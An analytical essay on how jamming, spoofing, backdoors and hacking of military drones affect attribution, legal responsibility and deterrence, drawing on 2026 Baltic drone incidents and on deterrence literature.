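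Area limits bar a weapon from attacking outside a set zone. They work well against programming mistakes and ordinary navigation errors that the weapon can detect, but are much weaker against spoofing, because the software uses the weapon's computed position to determine whether it is in the zone. False signals could make the software place a drone inside the zone when it is over a neutral country, or outside the zone when it is over its target. A second source of position, such as terrain images, makes this deception harder. A smaller zone protects more bystanders, but a mobile target can escape it more easily.

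A lock can also protect a weapon before launch. CSIS reports that one widely used Ukrainian guidance system requires a PIN before each mission, so someone who captures the drone can't use its targeting function without the code. The PIN adds a step for the crew and doesn't protect the drone once it is in the air.

### The answer for each kind of attack

More autonomy clearly helps against jamming of the command link. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, says semi-autonomous guidance has made mid-range drones much more resistant to jamming. A weapon that sends no video also gives an opponent no feed to intercept.

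An intruder cannot send forged commands to a weapon in flight if it has no receiver for them. The intruder would instead have to tamper with the software or mission data before launch, which requires access to a factory, a workshop or an update.

Autonomy makes little difference to whether a satellite receiver accepts false signals, but it removes the pilot who might notice the error. Better navigation can offset much of this disadvantage. A Ukrainian defence adviser says Russia has equipped some Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, to navigate by stored map images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). If this works well, Ukraine will find it harder to send them off course with false signals.

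Misleading images are a greater risk when a weapon picks its own targets, because nobody checks the choice. The risk is lower when the weapon only guides itself on the final approach, since a person has already confirmed the target. Decoys can fool that person too, but a printed pattern is unlikely to make them mistake a ferry for a radar vehicle.

Autonomy also makes backdoors more useful to an attacker. A piloted drone without a target-recognition model can't have a backdoor in one, although its other software may still contain hidden flaws.

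An owner who launches a weapon with no communications link gives up the ability to recall it, so an opponent has no recall signal to block.

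## Who is responsible for what a compromised weapon does?

In an ordinary missile strike, the state that launches the missile also intends the strike, so identifying the missile's owner mostly settles who is to blame. If someone has interfered with the weapon, investigators must separately establish who built it, who launched it, who interfered with it, and what each of them intended.

In the example of the strike drone that hits a neutral country's ferry, a foreign company may have built the drone, a navy launched it, and a rival falsified its position. The navy wanted to destroy a radar and the rival wanted to protect it, but neither wanted to hit a ferry.

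### Evidence for each question

Wreckage mainly shows who built a weapon. It is weaker evidence of who launched it, because states sell, copy and capture drones.

Radar tracks and onboard flight data are better evidence of where a drone came from, but a track may be short or incomplete. Newsday (2026) reported that during the Vilnius alert in May 2026, an official said the object's altitude and speed suggested it was a drone but did not show what kind it was or where it had taken off.

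Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said in August that when wreckage from a Ukrainian drone turns up, Lithuanian specialists examine its data systems and software and check the results with Ukraine. When a drone disappears from Lithuanian airspace without leaving wreckage, the ministry doesn't say whose it was, according to European Pravda's *Lithuanian defence minister does not believe Russian drone incursions were deliberate provocation* (2026). The method is careful, but part of the confirmation comes from Ukraine, which is at war and might prefer to hide its own mistakes, such as a badly programmed route.

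Signal monitoring helps identify who interfered, because several receivers together can locate a transmitter. Linking the transmitter's signals to a particular drone usually also requires the drone's own records. If an intruder tampered with the software instead, there may be no signal to record.

Intent leaves the least physical evidence. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, wrote that Russia was "deliberately redirecting" Ukrainian drones, according to Ukrinform's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones toward Baltic states*. Kaunas said in August that there was no evidence Russia had deliberately sent the drones found in Lithuania. The two ministers may have relied on different information, but the wreckage would look the same whether or not Russia had acted deliberately. Better evidence would have to come from intercepted orders, informants or a pattern across many flights,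 and collecting it can take a long time. According to DW (2026), two military drones entered Lithuania from Belarus in July 2025, and Lithuanian intelligence reported in March 2026 that both had probably come by mistake.

A government can publish photographs of wreckage with little risk. Flight data is more sensitive, because it could help Russia understand how Ukrainian drones navigate. Recordings of signals reveal what a monitoring station can pick up, and publishing intelligence can expose its source. The public therefore tends to get good evidence of who built a weapon and little evidence of what anyone intended. Governments can show allies the more sensitive evidence in private, but their own citizens have to trust their account of it.

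### The legal case against Russia

Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* analyses the diversions of March and May 2026 under international law. It starts from the general rules in the UN International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility. Under these rules, a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaks an obligation to another state.

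The interference counts as Russia's conduct because units of its armed forces almost certainly carried it out. It doesn't matter that the drones belonged to Ukraine. It also doesn't matter whether Russia wanted them to cross the border, because they would not have crossed without the interference. Onboard target-recognition software would not break this causal link as long as the interference contributed materially to the crossing.

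The table shows where the analysis leads under each rule.

| Rule | If Russia steered the drones into the Baltic states | If Russia only meant to defend its ports |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Breached | Breached |
| Ban on the use of force | Breached where drones did damage, and arguably elsewhere | Breached only if Russia knowingly disregarded the risk |
| "Armed attack" on the International Court of Justice's test | No | No |
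| "Armed attack" on the US view | Yes, at least where drones did damage | Only if the incident was a use of force |
| Neutrality | Breached | Probably breached, because Russia could foresee the risk |

Every state has exclusive sovereignty over its airspace, and the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, separately bars pilotless aircraft from flying over a country without its permission. An intrusion breaks these rules even if it is accidental. Just Security calls Russia's violation "irrefutable", but that is true only of drones that the interference diverted. If a drone strayed because Ukraine had programmed the wrong route, Russia did not cause the intrusion.

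Just Security also rejects the excuses Russia might offer. Force majeure covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it impossible to meet an obligation, but a state can't plead it when its own conduct contributed to the situation. Necessity, which covers a grave and imminent danger, fails partly because Russia's invasion led to the Ukrainian attacks. Russia can't claim self-defence because Ukraine is lawfully defending itself.

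The analysis concentrates on Russia, but by similar reasoning Ukraine could be partly responsible, since the drones would not have crossed if Ukraine hadn't launched them. More than one state can be responsible for the same harm. Self-defence justifies what Ukraine does to Russia, but the International Law Commission left open how far it excuses effects on third countries. In practice, the pressure on Ukraine has been political. Daily Herald reported that Estonia's Hanno Pevkur told Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible".

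### Can a state use force by accident?

The UN Charter forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Just Security considers the damage to the Latvian oil tanks and the Estonian power station serious enough to count as force. Drones that did no damage are a harder case. The International Court of Justice treated American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua as breaches of sovereignty, not as uses of force. Just Security leans towards treating armed drones more strictly, but relies partly on the minority view among the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations.

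The argument about intent is the weakest step. Just Security argues that force "against" a state implies a purpose, so a missile that strays into a country is not a use of force against it. But "against" can also describe where something lands, as when a storm throws a ship against the rocks. Just Security acknowledges that neither the UN Charter's ban on force nor the General Assembly's definition of aggression mentions intent.

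State practice gives the argument better support, because governments have generally not treated stray munitions as uses of force. But their restraint is ambiguous evidence, because a government that wants to avoid a war has good reason to accept that a missile was an accident, whatever it thinks the law says.

Just Security also makes a broad exception. If Russia knew, or should have known, that its interference was likely to send armed drones into neighbouring countries, but took no precautions and gave no warning, its disregard for the consequences could count as purpose. After the March crashes, Russia must have known about the risk.

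Whether a diversion was "likely" depends on whether lawyers consider each drone separately or all of them together. Estonia's figures suggest that at most 2 percent of the drones used against nearby targets entered its airspace. At that rate, any one drone would probably stay out. But if 100 drones each had an independent 2 percent chance of straying, the chance of at least one straying would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Russia couldn't fairly say that it expected none of them to cross, even if it could fairly say that it didn't expect a particular drone to.

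The best argument for requiring a purpose is that it helps prevent wars over accidents. The argument from the word "against" is weaker. On the US view, every use of force is an armed attack, which gives the victim a right to defend itself by force. If accidents also counted as uses of force, a country could lawfully strike back over a stray drone that broke a chimney. The drawback of requiring a purpose is that a state may escape the ban by disguising deliberate steering as ordinary defence.

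### Armed attack and neutrality

The International Court of Justice sets a higher threshold for an armed attack than the United States does. In its judgment on Nicaragua, it held that only "the most grave forms" of force qualify. In a later case, it declined to confirm that the mining of an American warship was an armed attack, although it left open whether mining a single ship could be enough. Damage to four empty oil tanks and a chimney falls below the Court's threshold. On the US view, the damage would qualify, but only if it resulted from a use of force.

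The Baltic states can still shoot down drones that enter their airspace. They can also take countermeasures (in law, non-violent steps that would otherwise be unlawful) to make Russia stop and pay reparations.

Neutrality law protects countries outside a war from its effects. A deliberate diversion would clearly violate it. Under the Tallinn experts' approach, an unintended diversion is not a violation if its effects were unforeseeable. If they were foreseeable, the approach requires weighing one side's interest in fighting effectively against the neutral country's interest in being left alone. Just Security considers this a close case but sides with the Baltic states, because the March crashes had alerted Russia and because protecting neutral territory from physical harm is central to neutrality law.

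Neutrality therefore gives the Baltic states a second claim that doesn't depend on proving intent, though it is weaker than their sovereignty claim. Russia could reply that they gave up their neutrality by arming Ukraine. Many Western lawyers hold that states can help a victim of aggression and stay neutral, but others disagree.

### Lithuania's false-flag warning

On 6 August 2026, Kaunas told the Lithuanian news outlet 15min that Russia might attack critical infrastructure in the Baltic region with Ukrainian-made drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia could use Ukrainian drones in false-flag strike against Baltic infrastructure*. Russia could build a working drone from the wreckage of drones that had come down on its territory. Kaunas called this a "theoretical possibility" and said there was no sign of an imminent attack, according to Peseckyte's *Russia might use fake Ukrainian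 drones to target Baltic infrastructure, Lithuania warns*. Lithuania nevertheless increased security at sites including its liquefied gas terminal and its electricity link with Poland.

The other Baltic states and Poland gave similar warnings, which Moscow dismissed as "scare stories", according to Transitions' *Poland and Baltics Warn of Russian False-Flag Strikes* (2026). The governments have not published the intelligence behind these warnings, so outsiders can't assess it. No such attack is publicly known to have happened.

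Such an operation would exploit the fact that the country that built a weapon may not be the one that launched it. Investigators would find genuine Ukrainian parts, and Russia could say that Ukraine had lost control of the drone or attacked a NATO country on purpose. Bajarūnas explains in *A Possible Russian False-Flag Drone Operation in the Baltic States* that Russia might prefer a rebuilt drone to a diverted one because a diverted drone is easier to push across a border than to guide to a particular substation.

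Bajarūnas also expects an "attribution crisis", in which false claims spread within minutes while the technical investigation takes much longer. Radar might show that the drone took off in Russia, and Ukraine's records might show that it had lost that drone months earlier. But some people would not believe Ukraine, because it would have an obvious interest in the result.

The warning makes a staged attack less useful to Russia, because people already know what to suspect. But if a Ukrainian drone went astray through Ukraine's own mistake, the same suspicion could lead people to blame Russia too quickly.

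### The Russian drone over Lithuania

On the night of 15 September, NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. The defence minister at first confirmed only that it had come from Belarus, according to Lrytas' *Kaunas provided more information on the downed drone* (2026). The next day President Gitanas Nausėda identified it as a Gerbera, a cheap Russian drone often used as a decoy. This one carried an explosive device. Preliminary information suggested that Russia had launched it at Ukraine and that Ukrainian electronic warfare had sent it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026).

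The case reverses the usual roles in the Baltic incidents. Russia built and launched the weapon, Ukraine apparently interfered with it, and neither seems to have intended it to reach Lithuania. Nausėda's finding was preliminary, and the public has not seen the data behind it. But it is more credible than most such statements because Lithuania supports Ukraine and had no obvious reason to clear Russia of a deliberate attack.

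If the finding is right, the rule that a state can breach another's sovereignty without intending to also applies to Ukraine. Ukraine has a better case for necessity than Russia because it didn't start the war. But necessity doesn't excuse serious harm to another state's essential interests, and an armed drone over central Lithuania arguably did such harm. In the remarks Meduza quotes, Nausėda called for earlier detection and did not criticise Ukraine.

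In October, Kaunas again gave a cause within about a day. He said a Ukrainian drone from an attack on St Petersburg had entered Lithuania after Russian electronic warfare affected it, according to Lrytas' *Kaunas* (2026). Quick explanations leave less time for rumours, but a government that has to correct one later will find it harder to convince people next time.

### Sirens in Kaliningrad

On 21 November, air-raid sirens sounded in Kaliningrad. The regional governor said that a "suspicious object coming from the direction of Lithuania" had set off the alert, according to *Drone alert sounds in Russian exclave after Putin’s veiled nuclear threat* (Bickerton, 2026). In October, President Putin had promised to defend Kaliningrad with "all arms at the disposal of our country", which many took as a reference to nuclear weapons.

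Social media posts claimed that Ukrainian drones had hit the naval port of Baltiysk. Lithuania's crisis management centre said it had detected no drones over the country that night and that the pictures of fires came from elsewhere, some from Iran (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania says it detected no drones after Kaliningrad claims*, 2026). Kaunas called the reports a psychological operation about events that "probably did not even happen" (Daily Baltic, *Kaunas says Kaliningrad reports aimed to provoke Lithuania*, 2026). Three days after the alert, the Lithuanian military said that only the sirens were confirmed (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania's military says Russia uses information attacks to intimidate residents*, 2026).

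The evidence against an attack is fairly good but not conclusive. Radar can miss a small, low-flying drone. The alert was in the Neman district, which borders Lithuania, so an object could have approached from Lithuania's direction without having been launched there.

It is less clear that Russia planned the scare. Katkus (2026), in *Lithuania was late to debunk Russia’s “NATO attack” scare over Kaliningrad*, says that a story about a Ukrainian provocation in Kaliningrad had spread in five languages two days before the sirens. That fits a planned operation, and Bajarūnas had warned that Russia might stage an attack there and blame a Baltic state. But if such stories circulate often, one will sometimes precede a real alert by chance. Katkus also runs a media-monitoring company, which benefits if people believe that monitoring could have given early warning.

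Ukrainian sources also spread the claim. Bickerton reports that the Kyiv Post described a strike, relying on an open-source channel. According to a Ukrainian news digest, local Russian authorities first called the alert a drill, the governor said there was no threat, and the state news agency TASS called the explosion photographs fake. Russian officials linked Lithuania to the object but did not accuse it of an attack.

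Russian media had gone further in March, after the first stray drones. Re:Baltica's *How Russian propaganda created the tale of Baltic’s opening the skies* traces the claim that the Baltic states had "officially opened" their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. A Telegram channel with over three million followers published it at 16:22 on 26 March, and a state television programme repeated it less than an hour later. Another channel had already called the incidents a "casus belli", a reason for war.

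On 6 April, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia had warned the three countries and that they would face consequences if they didn't listen (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026). Latvia told Re:Baltica that it had received no such warning. Russia was casting the countries that the drones had strayed into as accomplices of the country that had launched them.

### "Our weapon was hacked"

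A state whose weapon hits the wrong country may say that someone else had compromised the weapon. This can calm a crisis when the victim already doubts that the attack was deliberate. After the shootdown over Estonia in May, Ukraine apologised for an "unintended incident" without saying what had happened, according to The Journal's *Residents of Lithuania's capital told to shelter*. Estonia didn't need details because Ukraine had no reason to attack one of its main supporters.

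If a weapon's owner blames a hacker without offering evidence, an enemy learns very little, since both an innocent owner and an aggressor would make that claim. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the owner is innocent. If innocent and guilty owners are equally likely to blame a hacker, the victim should still put the chance at 50 percent after hearing the claim.

Opening the flight records to outside investigators would be more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of innocent owners would do so, but only 10 percent of guilty ones. The chance that an owner who opens the records is innocent then rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. If the owner refuses, it falls to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent. An innocent owner may still refuse in order to protect military secrets. An excuse is therefore more believable when a guilty state would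 find it hard to offer the same evidence.

The claim that a weapon was hijacked shields an aggressor when only the aggressor can check it. A state could strike a target deliberately, blame an unknown intruder and classify the records. The victim would then have to choose between retaliating without proof and accepting the damage. The claim is especially suspect if the state stood to gain from the strike, or if the state keeps launching the weapon unchanged after repeated incidents.

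The best evidence that a weapon was compromised comes from independent sources. If its navigation signals were spoofed, ships or phones in the area may have recorded false positions at the same time, and the weapon's owner can't easily fabricate records held by many different people. There is usually no such evidence of a backdoor or a stolen command key, because the main evidence would be inside the owner's systems.

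A warning before the weapon lands is also more persuasive than an explanation afterwards. Newsday reports that Belarus told Lithuania about the possible drone during the Vilnius alert in May. An owner who reports losing control while the weapon is still flying gives the other country a chance to shoot it down, which an attacker would normally want to avoid. The owner also loses something by grounding similar weapons and paying for the damage, though a rich aggressor might accept that loss.

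An owner that can credibly claim its weapon was hacked may still be responsible for what the weapon did. The hack might rebut an accusation that the owner used force on purpose, but the weapon's intrusion could still breach another state's sovereignty. To plead force majeure, the owner would have to show that the hack was beyond its control and that its own conduct hadn't contributed to it. That would be difficult for a military that had deployed a weapon with a flaw its testers had reported.

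## Does the risk of compromise weaken deterrence?

A deterrent has to work before anyone fires it, so it depends on what an opponent expects it to do. In a review of research on secret weapons, Holmes (2020) recalls that Henry Kissinger, the strategist and later US secretary of state, described deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by belief. The defender needs a weapon that works and the will to use it, and the opponent has to believe in both. Because the three factors are multiplied, the threat has no deterrent effect if any one of them is zero.

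Compromise directly reduces capability, since a jammed or tampered drone may not reach its target. It can also leave the two sides with different beliefs about that capability, because the opponent may know about the compromise when the owner does not. It can weaken the owner's will to use the drones as well, since a navy that suspects they might hit a neutral ferry may hesitate to launch them.

Automatic retaliation would remove the risk that a leader loses their nerve, but the threat would then depend entirely on the software. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which examines automated nuclear systems, warns that a state could try to hack such a system to prevent retaliation for its own first strike.

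### How two sound estimates can lead to war

Suppose a challenger is thinking of seizing an island. It would gain 40 from the seizure, in arbitrary units, and lose 100 if the defender punished it with drones. If the chance of punishment is p, the challenger's expected gain is 40 − 100p, so the threat deters it if p is above 40 percent.

The defender has tested its drones, thinks they work 90 percent of the time and intends to use them. It calculates that an attack would leave the challenger 50 worse off on average (40 − 90), so it refuses to make concessions. But the challenger has an exploit, a secret way to disable the drones through a flaw, and puts the chance of punishment at only 30 percent. It expects to gain 10 (40 − 30), so it attacks. Neither side has misjudged its own information, since the defender's tests were genuine and the exploit was real.

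Both sides might have preferred a deal. The challenger would have gained more from a concession worth 15 to it than from an attack worth 10, and the defender might have made that concession to avoid losing the island. But the defender had no reason to offer one, because it thought an attack would be irrational.

A general worry about hacking would have lowered the defender's estimate only slightly. If the defender had assumed a 10 percent chance that the challenger held such an exploit, the estimate would have fallen from 90 to 84 percent (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30).

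The same calculation applies to drones that defend the island instead of retaliating. Suppose the challenger gains 40 if the drones fail and loses 60 if they repel it. Its expected result is 40(1 − p) − 60p, which again equals 40 − 100p.

### Why the challenger keeps quiet

The challenger could try to win the island without fighting by telling the defender about the exploit. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains why this usually fails. If the challenger gives enough detail to be believed, the defender can fix the flaw, which in the example returns the chance of punishment to 90 percent. If the challenger gives no detail, the defender can't tell its claim from a bluff.

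Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Conventional forces face a milder version. Japan could not have used its plan to attack Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet. The problem is worse for cyber operations because disclosure can make them entirely useless. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

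Claiming a hijacking without proof may achieve little. Iran said it had hijacked the RQ-170, but this didn't persuade the United States to stop its drone flights, although American officials also believed something else had caused the loss.

The outcome of a crisis depends on what the defender finds out. Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish these possibilities for nuclear command systems:

| Has the challenger compromised the system? | What does the defender detect? | Likely result |
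|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | Deterrence holds |
| Yes | Nothing | War |
| Yes | A compromise it can't fix in time | The challenger can extract concessions for a while |
| No | A false alarm it can't resolve | The challenger can bluff |
| Yes or no | A real or imagined compromise that it believes it has fixed | Both sides again agree on the balance of power, but hostility grows |

Concessions extracted this way may not last, since the defender can withdraw them once it has fixed the flaw. A defender that can't fix the flaw might use its weapons before losing them.

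Gartzke and Lindsay think a crisis between a strong state and a weak one is the most dangerous kind, because the strong state can probably get into the weak one's systems and the weak one may not notice. Their main example is the United States and North Korea. The United States has allegedly tried to use cyber and electronic attacks to disable North Korean missiles before launch. If the attacks succeeded without North Korea noticing, the United States would be safer in a war, but North Korea might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

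### When states reveal a secret capability

States sometimes reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that the decision depends mostly on whether the state has, or could build, another capability that does the same job, and on whether the opponent could respond effectively. A state has most reason to conceal a unique capability that the opponent could easily counter.

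The main case in Austin Long's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, but it kept the capability secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and believed that the Soviets could easily fix the weakness. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy later gave the secret away, and the Soviets responded by building longer-range missiles and keeping their submarines closer to home.

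By the 1980s the United States had regained some of this capability. This time, officials spoke openly about it in Congress to convince Moscow that it could not win the competition. They thought the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew about the problem. Long judges that the disclosure was "fairly effective". That is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from the other strains on the Soviet Union at the time.

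CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command, was closer to a takeover. The public account of the programme is sketchy, but according to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, its methods included using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that the United States didn't signal this capability because the Soviets could then have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

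A state can also reveal what a weapon does but hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding them misleading information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. It would probably be harder to hide how an exploit works. If the challenger demonstrated one by forcing down one of the defender's drones, the defender would know to look for a flaw and might have the drone's records to examine.

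Green and Long's argument, applied to drones, suggests that states will hide some methods of attack but not others. They lose little by showing that they can jam or spoof satellite navigation, since many states can do it, opponents can see it happening, and better antennas take time to install. They would hide a stolen command key, because the owner could replace it quickly. It is less clear whether they would hide a backdoor, because training a clean model could take months, but an owner who learned of the backdoor might switch to other weapons the same day.

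If so, the most visible forms of interference probably threaten deterrence the least. A defender that regularly loses drones to jamming will lower its estimate of how well they work, bringing it closer to its adversary's estimate.

Long argues that disclosure is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what an opponent builds. After disclosure in a crisis, the opponent might back down, fix the flaw and return to the dispute two years later. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the further risk that the technology will spread.

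### The case that doubt restrains aggressors

The challenger may have good reasons to doubt its exploit. Its estimate of a 30 percent chance of punishment could mean that the exploit has a two-in-three chance of disabling every drone and a one-in-three chance of doing nothing (90 percent × 1/3). If the challenger's confidence in the exploit fell below about 56 percent, its estimate would rise above 40 percent, and the threat would deter it again.

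Confidence could fall that far quite quickly. If a routine software update has a 5 percent chance each month of removing the flaw, the exploit's chance of working drops from 67 to 54 percent in four months. The challenger could test the exploit, but a test might reveal it. Holmes adds that a secret weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. An exploit that may soon stop working also gives its owner a reason to attack while it still works, so its short life can either strengthen or weaken deterrence.

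Secrecy can also keep an exploit from influencing a leader's decision at all. Green and Long describe American war games in which participants had to trust that secret capabilities existed and would work, without being told what they were. One participant called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". A leader who knows so little about an exploit may be unwilling to rely on it when deciding whether to start a war.

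An aggressor may also doubt its own weapons. Suppose the challenger needs drones to take the island, and gains 40 only if they work. With a 30 percent chance of punishment, its expected loss is 30, so the attack is worthwhile only if the drones have more than a 75 percent chance of working. If the challenger suspects that the defender also has an exploit, it may not be that confident.

This restraint weakens when the challenger has more to gain. If the island were worth 90 to the challenger, its drones would need only a one-in-three chance of success to justify an attack. Doubt about autonomous systems can also make defenders less willing to respond, which an aggressor might exploit. Such doubt is therefore most likely to prevent wars when the aggressor needs a quick, reliable success and has only a modest amount to gain.

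Gartzke and Lindsay accept that fear of compromise may make states more careful. But they expect states whose weapons have been compromised to underestimate the problem, as the defender in the example did.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI may make deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". An attacker that can't tell real launchers from false ones can't be sure of preventing retaliation. Some analysts fear that AI will instead let a state find and destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons.

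### Forces that don't share a flaw

A defender with several kinds of weapon may still deter a challenger that has compromised one of them. Suppose the defender also has crewed aircraft that could inflict the same punishment and whose chance of success is independent of the drones'. If the aircraft have a 15 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of punishment rises from 30 to 40.5 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.85), which is just enough to deter the challenger.

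I think the most persuasive reason to doubt that compromised drones would undermine a major military power's deterrence is the variety of its other weapons. Such a state has missiles, aircraft, ships and perhaps nuclear weapons, and an attacker would need to disable most of them. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) makes a similar point about nuclear forces. Against a varied force, an attacker has to develop a separate exploit for each kind of weapon, which takes time and money. A single exploit could affect many weapons if they share a component, such as a semiconductor or a satellite navigation system, although tampering with a supply chain takes years of planning.

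The defender must also be plausibly willing to use the backup. In Kissinger's terms, other weapons may give a state the capability, but it may still lack the will. A state might threaten to destroy an invading fleet with drones, but few would believe that it would answer the loss of a small island with nuclear missiles. Crewed aircraft raise a similar problem if the public will accept losing drones but not pilots.

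A small state that relies on a single type of drone is much more exposed to compromise than a state with a varied force. Cheap drones appeal to such a state because it can't afford more variety.

### Allies that depend on another state's software

Small states also often buy their drones, or the software that runs them, from a larger ally, so their threats depend partly on that supplier. Suppose a small state's drones work 90 percent of the time if the supplier keeps providing updates and satellite links, and not at all otherwise. If the challenger thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the supplier will stay involved, it puts the chance of punishment at 45 percent, and deterrence holds. If it thinks the chance is 40 percent, the figure falls to 36 percent, and deterrence fails even without a hack. SpaceX's refusal to switch on Starlink near Crimea in 2022 is one reason a challenger might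 doubt that a supplier will stay involved.

An exploit makes the problem worse because the supplier and the ally may know different things. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that an ally might take provocative risks under the protection of a nuclear power without realising that the protection "was actually full of holes". The same could happen with drones if the supplier learns of a flaw and says nothing, since the ally may stand firm in a crisis because it still believes the original test results. But if the supplier tells every customer, an opponent is more likely to learn of the flaw before all the drones have been repaired.

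Conversely, a supplier that holds an exploit against the common enemy may act more boldly than its allies think wise, and it can't tell them why. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this to cause discord and perhaps lead some allies to arrange their own protection.

Sharing the secret more widely would help, but Long notes that alliances find this difficult. The few members with full access could write the plans and hand them to the others. The United States has an especially close intelligence relationship with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An ally outside such a group may have to defend itself with weapons whose weaknesses others understand better than it does.

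Dependence on a large supplier can sometimes help a small state. The supplier can probably find and repair flaws that the state would miss. It may also have its own reason to fix them, since an exploit that disables its ally's drones could disable its own.

### How much comes from nuclear theory?

Most of this theory was developed for nuclear forces. For example, *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, starts from the classic model of nuclear deterrence as a game of chicken. Models like this can show that an argument is consistent, but not that leaders would behave that way.

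Gartzke and Lindsay observe that states can display their nuclear forces fairly safely, because knowing about a missile does little to help an opponent stop it. Rivals therefore roughly agree on what a nuclear war would do to them, and a secret exploit destroys that agreement. Drones are different, because a state that explains how its drones navigate makes them easier to divert. Rivals are therefore already unsure about one another's drones, so a secret exploit has less agreement to destroy.

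But a mistake would also do the attacker much less harm. An attacker that wrongly believes it has disabled a nuclear arsenal may lose its cities, while one that is wrong about drones may lose some ships. This makes it more tempting to gamble on an exploit. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

Drones are also quicker to fix than nuclear weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Drone makers can often change their software much faster, which shortens the time an exploit stays usable.

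The evidence for the main claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Owners adapt once they discover a weakness | Observed, including in Soviet submarines and Russia's new Shahed antennas |
| States hide fragile capabilities and reveal robust ones | Cold War case studies |
| A secret exploit can make both sides stand firm | Theory and formal models, mostly about nuclear crises |
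| Doubt about one's own weapons encourages restraint | A wargame about a nuclear crisis |
| Varied forces preserve deterrence | Mainly reasoning about nuclear forces |

The wargame by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) only partly supports the case for restraint, because players who held an exploit tended to be overconfident in it. The exploit was also for a nuclear command system rather than a fleet of drones.

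Schneider argues that far too much of the literature on cyber operations and nuclear stability rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what cyberattacks can do and how leaders would respond. She notes that studies of real cyber operations have found little sign that such operations make crises more violent. This is reassuring, but few if any of those operations disabled weapons that a state relied on to deter an attack.

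The war in Ukraine doesn't show whether the risk of compromise weakens deterrence. Russia kept launching Shaheds even though Ukraine was diverting many of them, but deterrence had already failed by then. There appears to be no public case of a state starting a war because it had secretly disabled the other side's drones. If compromise has ever weakened deterrence without causing a war, for example by making a government more aggressive in negotiations, the public would probably not know.

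## Would a compromised weapon start or widen a war?

A compromised weapon could lead to war even between governments that deter each other well. A state might attack early because it fears losing its drones, or mistake a stray drone for an attack. Automated weapons on both sides might start fighting before anyone can stop them. A third party might use one country's weapon to provoke another country. Researchers have tested only some of these possibilities. In most of the experiments, people have shown more restraint than the theories predict, but none of the experiments included a diverted drone that had killed someone.

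### Using the drones before losing them

*Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) describes a capability/vulnerability paradox. Networks and software make weapons much more effective, but armed forces that depend on them also give their enemies something new to attack. For example, the analogue version of the SA-3, a Soviet-designed air defence missile, had an advertised 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and a digital upgrade raised this to between 72 and 99 percent. But in 2007 Israeli aircraft entered Syria without any reaction from its upgraded air defences, and later reports suggested that a cyber attack had shut them down.

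In a crisis, the paradox gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker side may see no chance of winning unless it cripples the stronger side's networks. The stronger side knows this, so it has a reason to destroy the weaker side's means of attacking those networks. In *Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, Schneider compares this with Japan's dependence on oil in 1941, when an American embargo threatened to immobilise the Japanese navy and contributed to the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Schneider thinks armed forces are most stable when they use networks but can still fight without them, and that the danger could grow as they centralise their systems and rely more on data.

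To see how strong this pressure might be, suppose a navy has 100 drones and believes that waiting carries a 30 percent chance of losing 60 of them to its rival's interference. The expected loss is 18 drones (0.3 × 60), or $900,000 if each costs $50,000. No sensible government would start a war to save that amount, but losing the drones matters much more if the navy then has to fight without them.

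Suppose also that a war would cost the navy 100, in arbitrary units, if it struck first with all its drones. If it waits and war comes anyway, it pays the same 100, plus a 30 percent chance of the extra cost of fighting with only 40 drones. If it waits and war never comes, it pays almost nothing. Since striking first makes war certain, it makes sense only if war was already likely:

| Extra cost of fighting with 40 drones instead of 100 | Expected extra cost if war comes after waiting | Striking first pays if the chance of war is above |
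|---|---|---|
| 10 (the drones hardly matter) | 3 | 97% |
| 50 | 15 | 87% |
| 200 (the drones decide the war) | 60 | 63% |

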